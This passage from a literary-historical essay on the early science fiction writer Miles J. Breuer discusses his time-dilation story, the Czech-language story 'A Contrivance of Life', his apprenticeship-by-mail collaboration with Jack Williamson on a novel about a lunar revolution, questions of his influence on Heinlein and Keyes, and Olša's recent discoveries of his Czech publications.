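Breuer used relativity more literally in "The Fitzgerald Contraction," which appeared in *Science Wonder Stories* in January 1930, two months before "The Gostak and the Doshes." The title refers to a proposal that the Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald made in 1889. Sharp explains in *Length contraction* that two American experimenters, Michelson and Morley, had failed to detect the aether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. FitzGerald suggested that moving bodies shrink slightly along their direction of motion, which would hide the aether's effect. Bodies do contract in this way, but there is no aether.

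The story is better known for a related effect called time dilation. A clock that moves at high speed relative to an observer runs slow by that observer's reckoning. If a traveler moves at a steady speed v, the time that passes outside is the time that passes aboard multiplied by

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

At 99% of the speed of light, γ is about 7.1, so one year aboard the ship is about seven years outside. At the speed of an airliner the difference is far too small to notice.

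Breuer's title makes sense even for a story about time, because the same factor governs length contraction and time dilation. If a ship travels to a star seven light-years away, people at home might measure the trip as a little over seven years, while the ship's slower clocks record only one. To the traveler, the clocks run normally, but the distance to the star has shrunk to about one light-year, so the trip takes a year.

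Olša told Science Fiction Ruminations that the novelist Robert Silverberg thought this was most probably the first science fiction story based on time dilation. The French physicist Paul Langevin had already described the idea in 1911, with a traveler who spends two years in a very fast projectile and returns to an Earth that is two hundred years older. Another candidate for the first such story is Wertenbaker's "The Man from the Atom," which Gernsback first published in 1923. Its hero grows larger than the universe and finds that ages have passed on Earth in what seemed to him a short time. But that effect comes from his size and has no basis in Einstein's theory.

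If time dilation means the effect of speed, Silverberg may well be right, at least about American magazines. His claim is less certain for stories in other languages or in obscure periodicals. Historians missed the first version of Breuer's own novel for nearly a century because it appeared in an obscure periodical.

### "A Contrivance of Life"

"Padělané žití" (literally "Counterfeit Living"), one of Breuer's last stories, returns to Czech Nebraska and involves a much smaller machine. It appeared in the *Amerikán* for 1943, and Carleton Bulkin translated it into English as *A Contrivance of Life* (2023).

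Lumír Jelínek, a farmer's son with an engineering degree, runs a failing movie theater. He has locked himself upstairs to build a projector that reproduces every sensation. Films already have sound and color, so he wants to add smell, touch and taste. He expects taste to be the hardest. He pays no attention to his bookkeeper, Milada, who is in love with him. His father wants him to marry her and take over the farm.

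For the first test, Lumír straps himself into a chair and plays a film of a wheat harvest. He smells gasoline and straw, feels the tractor's steering wheel shudder and gets hot in the sun. When the farmhands sit down to a huge meal, he becomes so hungry that he stops the machine, runs across the street and orders a steak, although he ate lunch an hour earlier. Lumír considers the test a complete success, but he never took a bite of the meal in the film, so he still doesn't know whether the machine can reproduce taste.

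His second film is about a knight who defends a princess. Milada comes upstairs and sees Lumír apparently covered in blood. When she realizes it is a movie, she angrily throws her flashlight, which hits the machine. Sparks fly, she screams for help, and he catches her as she slumps. He feels something none of his films has given him, and kisses her. The theater burns down, and they leave for the farm. Lumír reflects that no machine could make him this happy.

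The plot is sentimental, but Breuer put some thought into the films. In them, Lumír has been building an elaborate copy of a life he could have had by driving five miles. He tells his father that he doesn't like farming, then makes his first film about a harvest. The princess has red hair and blue eyes, like Milada.

Breuer doesn't give the machine a fair test, because an accident destroys it before anyone can find out whether it could also produce that last feeling. The invention wasn't new by then. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) had "feelies," films that audiences could feel, and in 1935 Stanley Weinbaum wrote a story about goggles that appealed to all five senses. Breuer added the Czech small town as a specific alternative to the machine, with details such as its dumplings.

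The story is very unlikely to be the work of a sick man who was giving up on modern life, although Bulkin's introduction encourages that reading by dating the story after Breuer's breakdown in December 1942 and his move to Los Angeles. It appeared in the *Amerikán* almanac for 1943, and people need an almanac by the start of the year it covers. If the 1943 volume came out the year before, as the one for 1927 had, it was already in print, or nearly so, when Breuer broke down.

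But the story can't be much older than that. Lumír was a child when films gained sound in the late 1920s, and he finished college at least four years before the story begins. Unless Breuer set it in the future, he probably wrote it between about 1940 and 1942. He was still running the Lincoln practice alone then, and the story's hero works day and night and has no time for anybody.

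## Collaborations and reputation

Breuer's best-known collaborator was Jack Williamson, who sold his first story at twenty and was still publishing science fiction in his nineties. Williamson became one of the genre's central authors and continued to credit Breuer for helping him at the start. His grateful recollections are the main source on what Breuer was like to work with.

### An apprenticeship by mail

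Williamson grew up on an isolated farm in eastern New Mexico. He had only six years of schooling before he sold his first story, as he told McCaffery in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991). That story, "The Metal Man," appeared in the December 1928 *Amazing Stories*, the same issue as Breuer's "The Appendix and the Spectacles."

Accounts of how Breuer and Jack Williamson met differ slightly. SF Encyclopedia's *Williamson, Jack* traces the contact to two early fan organizations, the International Science Correspondence Club and the American Interplanetary Society. *The Early Jack Williamson*, an article on Williamson's first years as a writer, mentions only the society and dates the contact to 1929. They can't have met through the society, because its founders first met in April 1930, when the pair's first joint story was already in print, so the correspondence club is more likely.

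Williamson asked Breuer, who was nineteen years older, to take him on as a kind of apprentice. *The Early Jack Williamson* quotes Williamson's later explanation of their method. They discussed ideas in letters, and then, in his words, "I did the writing. He revised and criticized." They split the money equally.

It is less clear who supplied the ideas. SF Encyclopedia describes both joint works as mainly Williamson's writing from Breuer's ideas, and Black Gate credits Breuer with the idea for the novel. Williamson's description is less definite, since ideas discussed by mail rarely end up belonging to one person. Breuer probably proposed the premises and Williamson worked out much of the rest. An equal split favored Breuer because Williamson put in more hours, but Williamson also received lessons and shared a byline with a better-known writer.

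Breuer mostly taught Williamson restraint. Williamson was infatuated with A. Merritt's lush fantasies about lost races, and he recalled that Breuer taught him to curb his "wild melodrama and purple adjectives." He told McCaffery that Breuer stressed ideas, themes and character and had no interest in pure escapism. In Tibbetts's 1983 interview, *Wonder's Child*, which shares its title with Williamson's memoir, he also mentioned plotting and believability.

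Williamson also tried to collaborate with Merritt, and in the fall of 1930 he wrote about 20,000 words of a novel about explorers who find a huge, sentient crystal in an Asian desert. Merritt sent back a short, noncommittal comment and never returned the manuscript. Breuer, by contrast, worked through the drafts of his collaborations with Williamson, which were published.

The Merritt episode also suggests that Breuer's teaching took effect slowly. Williamson wrote those pages around the time he and Breuer were finishing their novel, and he was still publishing Merritt-style adventures in 1933. H. G. Wells also influenced him away from Merritt's style. Williamson told Tibbetts that he discovered Wells's short stories about when he started writing and found them more realistic and more dependent on ideas. Breuer admired Wells too, so it is hard to separate what Williamson learned from each.

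The partnership ended after the novel. Olša told Science Fiction Ruminations that Williamson had learned everything he wanted, but the split was probably warmer than that suggests. *Miles Breuer, Noble Amateur* includes extracts from Williamson's memoir, *Wonder's Child* (1984), in which he remembered Breuer as "a cordial and generous host" during a stop in Lincoln. He also wrote that he owed Breuer a considerable debt. Money may have mattered as well. Williamson sold at least seven stories of his own in 1931, and he was trying to live on a penny a word or less, so he had good reason to stop sharing his checks.

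### "The Girl from Mars" and "A Baby on Neptune"

The first joint story, "The Girl from Mars" (1929), was a 24-page pamphlet that cost ten cents. Gernsback published it as the first in his Science Fiction Series. According to Author Wars' *The Girl from Mars*, a bibliographic listing, the series was meant to promote his new magazines. Frank R. Paul, who had painted most of Gernsback's covers, illustrated the pamphlet.

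The pamphlet matters more to book collectors than to critics. SF Encyclopedia suggests it may be the first separate book with the words "science fiction" on its cover. It was Williamson's first book and the only fiction by Breuer published in book form during his lifetime.

Breuer's other collaborator was Clare Winger Harris, one of the first women to write for the science fiction magazines under her own name. Their story "A Baby on Neptune" appeared in *Amazing Stories* in December 1929. How they divided the work is unknown. *Miles Breuer, Noble Amateur* doubts that Breuer had the same arrangement with her as with Williamson, because Harris had a bigger reputation than Breuer. He probably did not, since she had been selling stories for several years and did not need a teacher.

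### "The Birth of a New Republic"

The novel filled much of the Winter 1931 *Amazing Stories Quarterly*. The fullest account of it is *The Birth of a New Republic*, Sandy Ferber's Fantasy Literature review of a modern reprint. The narrator, John Adams, Jr., is a very old man looking back about seventy years to the Moon's war of independence, which began in 2325.

By then corporations have replaced national governments as the real powers on Earth. The strongest is the Metals Corporation, which controls manufacturing and spaceships, and therefore all trade with the Moon's three cities. It cuts the prices it pays lunar miners and farmers, and it destroys one of their few illegal ships. The colonists revolt, with help from Metals' rival, the Transportation Corporation, or Tranco.

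Breuer and Williamson openly modeled their story on the American Revolution. The rebel general is George Warrington, who becomes the first president. The great orator is Henry Patrick, the leading scientist is Benjamin F. Gardiner, and a man named Benedict turns out to be a traitor. Metals' chief general wears a red coat. The rebels' main friend at Tranco, Lafollette, corresponds to Lafayette, the French ally of the American revolutionaries, but his name also recalls Robert La Follette, the Wisconsin senator who had spent his career fighting railroads and monopolies. Readers in the farm states would have recognized the complaint about prices from their own time and region.

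Fantasy Literature praises the novel's realism, especially its unglamorous voyage to the Moon. The Adams family spends three weeks in space, many passengers fall ill, and the narrator's two-year-old sister dies of a deficiency of "vitamin J." The vitamin sounds like the physician's contribution, as researchers were still discovering vitamins and naming them by letter at the time. The length of the trip is less realistic. Three weeks implies an average speed of under 500 miles an hour, but a ship coasting directly to the Moon would arrive within days. A ship moving that slowly would have to burn fuel almost all the way to avoid falling back. The trip makes more sense as an emigrant voyage. Either man could have drawn on family stories for it, because Breuer's father had crossed the Atlantic at ten and Williamson's family had reached New Mexico by covered wagon.

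Even if Breuer was curbing wild melodrama, a good deal of it remains in the later chapters, which have disintegrator rays, giant bats in a jungle under the lunar surface, and red, elephantine natives who eat people.

Ferber enjoyed all this and found only small faults, such as a second chapter that presents the political background as a children's educational tape, and a Tycho crater nearly three times as wide as the real one. Others have been less enthusiastic. SF Encyclopedia calls the novel a political melodrama, and Olša told Science Fiction Ruminations that it is not so interesting today except for its influence on Robert Heinlein.

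### Heinlein and Keyes

Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), one of the most admired American science fiction novels, is also about a lunar colony that declares independence from Earth. In the interview, Olša says that Heinlein "confirmed" the earlier novel as an inspiration, but he doesn't say where or when Heinlein did so. Nebraska Authors also lists Heinlein among the writers Breuer inspired, but gives no evidence. Fantasy Literature says only that Heinlein was "supposedly" influenced.

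The closest thing to a statement by Heinlein is a quotation in the publisher's description of Olša's 2025 book, which Book and Mortar reproduces. Heinlein calls the novel "very, very solid," one of his favorites and far ahead of other work of the period. The description gives no source for the quotation. His praise also doesn't show that he drew on the novel, and some of it may reflect his friendship with Williamson. Williamson told Tibbetts in 1983 that the novel was about a revolution on the Moon and did not mention Heinlein, although nobody had asked him about the connection.

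Heinlein very likely read Breuer and Williamson's 1931 novel, and it may well have given him the idea for the lunar revolution in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, but a dated letter or interview would be needed to show that it did. In both books, the colonists resent a monopoly that sets the price of what they produce, so the books share more than a revolt. But both also retell the American Revolution, which was partly a quarrel about trade, and Heinlein's rebels declare independence on the Fourth of July. The elements Heinlein's readers remember best, including a computer that becomes conscious and joins the conspiracy, have no counterpart in descriptions of the 1931 novel.

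The case that Breuer influenced Daniel Keyes is much weaker. In Breuer's "The Perfect Planet" (*Amazing Stories*, May 1932), a gas changes people's intelligence. In Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon," published as a story in 1959 and as a novel in 1966, an operation temporarily makes a man with an intellectual disability brilliant. Olša noticed the similarity, but told Science Fiction Ruminations that it may be accidental and that we will most probably never know.

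The resemblance between "The Perfect Planet" and Keyes's story is probably accidental. Keyes was four years old when "The Perfect Planet" appeared, and no anthology seems to have reprinted it, so he would have had to find an old magazine. He later said his story came from feeling that his education was separating him from his parents, and from a student in a class for slow learners who asked, while Keyes was teaching, whether he could move to a regular class if he worked hard and became smart. Keyes's story also depends on the man's own progress reports, whose spelling and grammar improve and then decay. Many science fiction writers were interested in altering intelligence, so that shared interest is weak evidence of influence.

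### From magazine star to anthology author

Williamson recalled that around 1930 Breuer had fans and "his name on magazine covers," and Olša writes that American readers regarded him as a real star of the genre. His fame depended on new stories appearing every month or two, and it faded when they stopped.

After Breuer's death, Williamson tried to publish a book containing "Paradise and Iron" and a couple of stories. Olša mentions the attempt in Science Fiction Ruminations but doesn't say why it failed. The timing was reasonable, because small presses had begun to publish old magazine serials in hardcover, including Williamson's own *The Legion of Space* in 1947.

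Anthologists did more for Breuer than book publishers. Harris included "A Baby on Neptune" in her own collection in 1947, and from 1949 editors reprinted several of his solo stories repeatedly:

| Story | Editors who reprinted it |
| --- | --- |
| "The Gostak and the Doshes" | Donald Wollheim (1949), Groff Conklin (1953, 1962), Robert Silverberg and Martin Greenberg (1983), Isaac Asimov and Greenberg (1985) |
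| "The Captured Cross-Section" | Wollheim (1950), Clifton Fadiman (1958), Silverberg (1973) |
| "The Appendix and the Spectacles" | Conklin (1950), Fadiman (1962) |
| "The Man with the Strange Head" | Conklin (1950), Greenberg (1987) |
| "The Hungry Guinea Pig" | Conklin (1955), David Hartwell and Kathryn Cramer (1994) |

Three of the five stories are about dimensions. In "The Appendix and the Spectacles," a surgeon removes an appendix through the fourth dimension without cutting the skin. Fadiman's two books collected mathematical stories and curiosities for general readers, so this part of Breuer's work was also published outside science fiction. Each story is short and has one clear idea, which would work in almost any prose.

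Williamson wrote in his memoir that he was sorry to see Breuer "so completely forgotten." Breuer's story "The Gostak and the Doshes" was better remembered than he was. According to Black Gate, its title had become a catchphrase in early fandom.

Olša believes that if Breuer had lived another ten years, he would have been widely anthologized and would have joined the debates about the new science fiction. His work was more or less widely anthologized anyway, but it is doubtful that he would have joined the debates. *Miles Breuer, Noble Amateur* notes that he sold nothing to *Astounding* after 1932 and suggests that its later editors, F. Orlin Tremaine and John W. Campbell, found his work old-fashioned. Campbell's magazine soon led the field. Williamson adapted to it quickly, while Breuer was already complaining about the genre in 1937.

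### Good ideas, plain prose

Critics have mostly agreed about Breuer's strengths and weaknesses. The critic John Clute considers him "intelligent though somewhat crude" and especially good at expressing fresh ideas, a judgment that remains in the SF Encyclopedia entry Clute now shares with Olša. The British editor Walter Gillings thought Breuer had written some of the most intriguing stories in the early volumes of *Amazing Stories*. Gillings had a stake in this, since his magazine *Tales of Wonder* had reprinted two of them in 1941.

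Williamson ranked Breuer "among the first and best of the amateurs" whom Gernsback published, but thought the work "scarcely outstanding" by later standards. He also quoted Clute's verdict, so their opinions are not fully independent. He concluded that Breuer's vision was "nobler than anything he did," a fairly severe judgment from a friend who had benefited from Breuer's editing.

Ondřej Neff is harsher still, writing in his foreword to Olša's 2023 book that nothing Breuer wrote belongs to great literature. He calls it symptomatic literature, which takes the imprint of its period like modeling clay, whereas a real artist reshapes the period. This is fair to much of the fiction but less fair to "The Gostak and the Doshes," which readers have continued to apply to later slogans.

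Breuer taught Williamson to control his prose, mainly by showing him what to leave out. Breuer had a reputation for crude prose himself, but excess adjectives are easier to see in someone else's draft. Black Gate values his interest in what inventions do to people rather than in the gadgets themselves, which seems a better defense of him than originality alone.

### The collection and the Czech discoveries

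Breuer's first solo collection, *The Man with the Strange Head*, came out in 2008, more than sixty years after his death. Michael Page of the University of Nebraska chose ten stories for it, along with "Paradise and Iron" and the editorial "The Future of Scientifiction."

Page left out two anthology favorites, "The Captured Cross-Section" and "The Hungry Guinea Pig," and six of the ten stories he chose seem never to have appeared in a book before. One of the six was "Mechanocracy" (1932), whose title means rule by machines. Read alongside the novel, stories like this make Breuer look more like a critic of technology than an inventor of mathematical puzzles. But all the fiction came from the science fiction magazines, so the book did not change the usual account of his beginnings as a writer.

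Olša changed that account almost by accident. In 2019, knowing his next diplomatic post would be in Los Angeles, he looked for science fiction writers connected with the American West and saw that Breuer had died in that city. He then noticed a remark in an online database that "The Man Without an Appetite" had first appeared in Czech in *Bratrský Věstník*. He told Science Fiction Ruminations that he asked a librarian at the Czech National Museum to check its few issues from 1916 and 1917. She found nothing under the name Miles J. Breuer but did find a story by Miloslav J. Breuer. Olša soon found four more.

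Anyone who took the database seriously could have found the clue, but an American scholar would have needed to read Czech to follow it far, and few Czechs had any reason to look because nobody had translated Breuer's magazine stories. Olša published a booklet in 2020, a Czech book in 2023 and an expanded English version, *Dreaming of Autonomous Vehicles*, in 2025. The Czech consulate in Los Angeles, which he headed from December 2020, co-published the booklet. A consulate has an interest in promoting a Czech pioneer of science fiction, so there is reason for some caution about Olša's rankings of Breuer's importance. This doesn't affect the stories he found, which anyone can read in the old periodicals.

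Some further discoveries may be unflattering. Olša says he has not yet thoroughly studied Breuer's writing for *Social Science*, which includes "The Legion of the Fittest" (1931), a novelette that has never been reprinted. In it, a society with shrinking resources spends most of them on people who are insane, ill or uneducated. Olša suggests that the story may be a response to the Depression. The title and premise also sound like eugenics, the movement to improve the population by controlling who had children, which was popular among educated Americans of Breuer's generation. The premise alone does not show whether Breuer endorsed or attacked such ideas.

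The newest interest in Breuer comes from the self-driving cars in "Paradise and Iron" and its 1924 Czech version. Olša told Science Fiction Ruminations that the Petersen Automotive Museum in Los Angeles had added the 1924 date to its permanent exhibition on autonomous vehicles. He probably means the exhibit about the driverless taxi company Waymo, which is temporary. *Driven by Possibility*, the museum's web page for that exhibit, dates it from August 2024 to July 2028 and mentions science fiction in general but not Breuer, so the evidence for the display is Olša's statement.

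Some readers who would never have looked for an old pulp writer have found Breuer because of the cars. Rogerson, who writes about connected technology, had not heard of Breuer before attending a panel on his life at the World Science Fiction Convention in Seattle in August 2025. He bought Olša's biography and ordered a copy of "Paradise and Iron," the novel Williamson had failed to get published.
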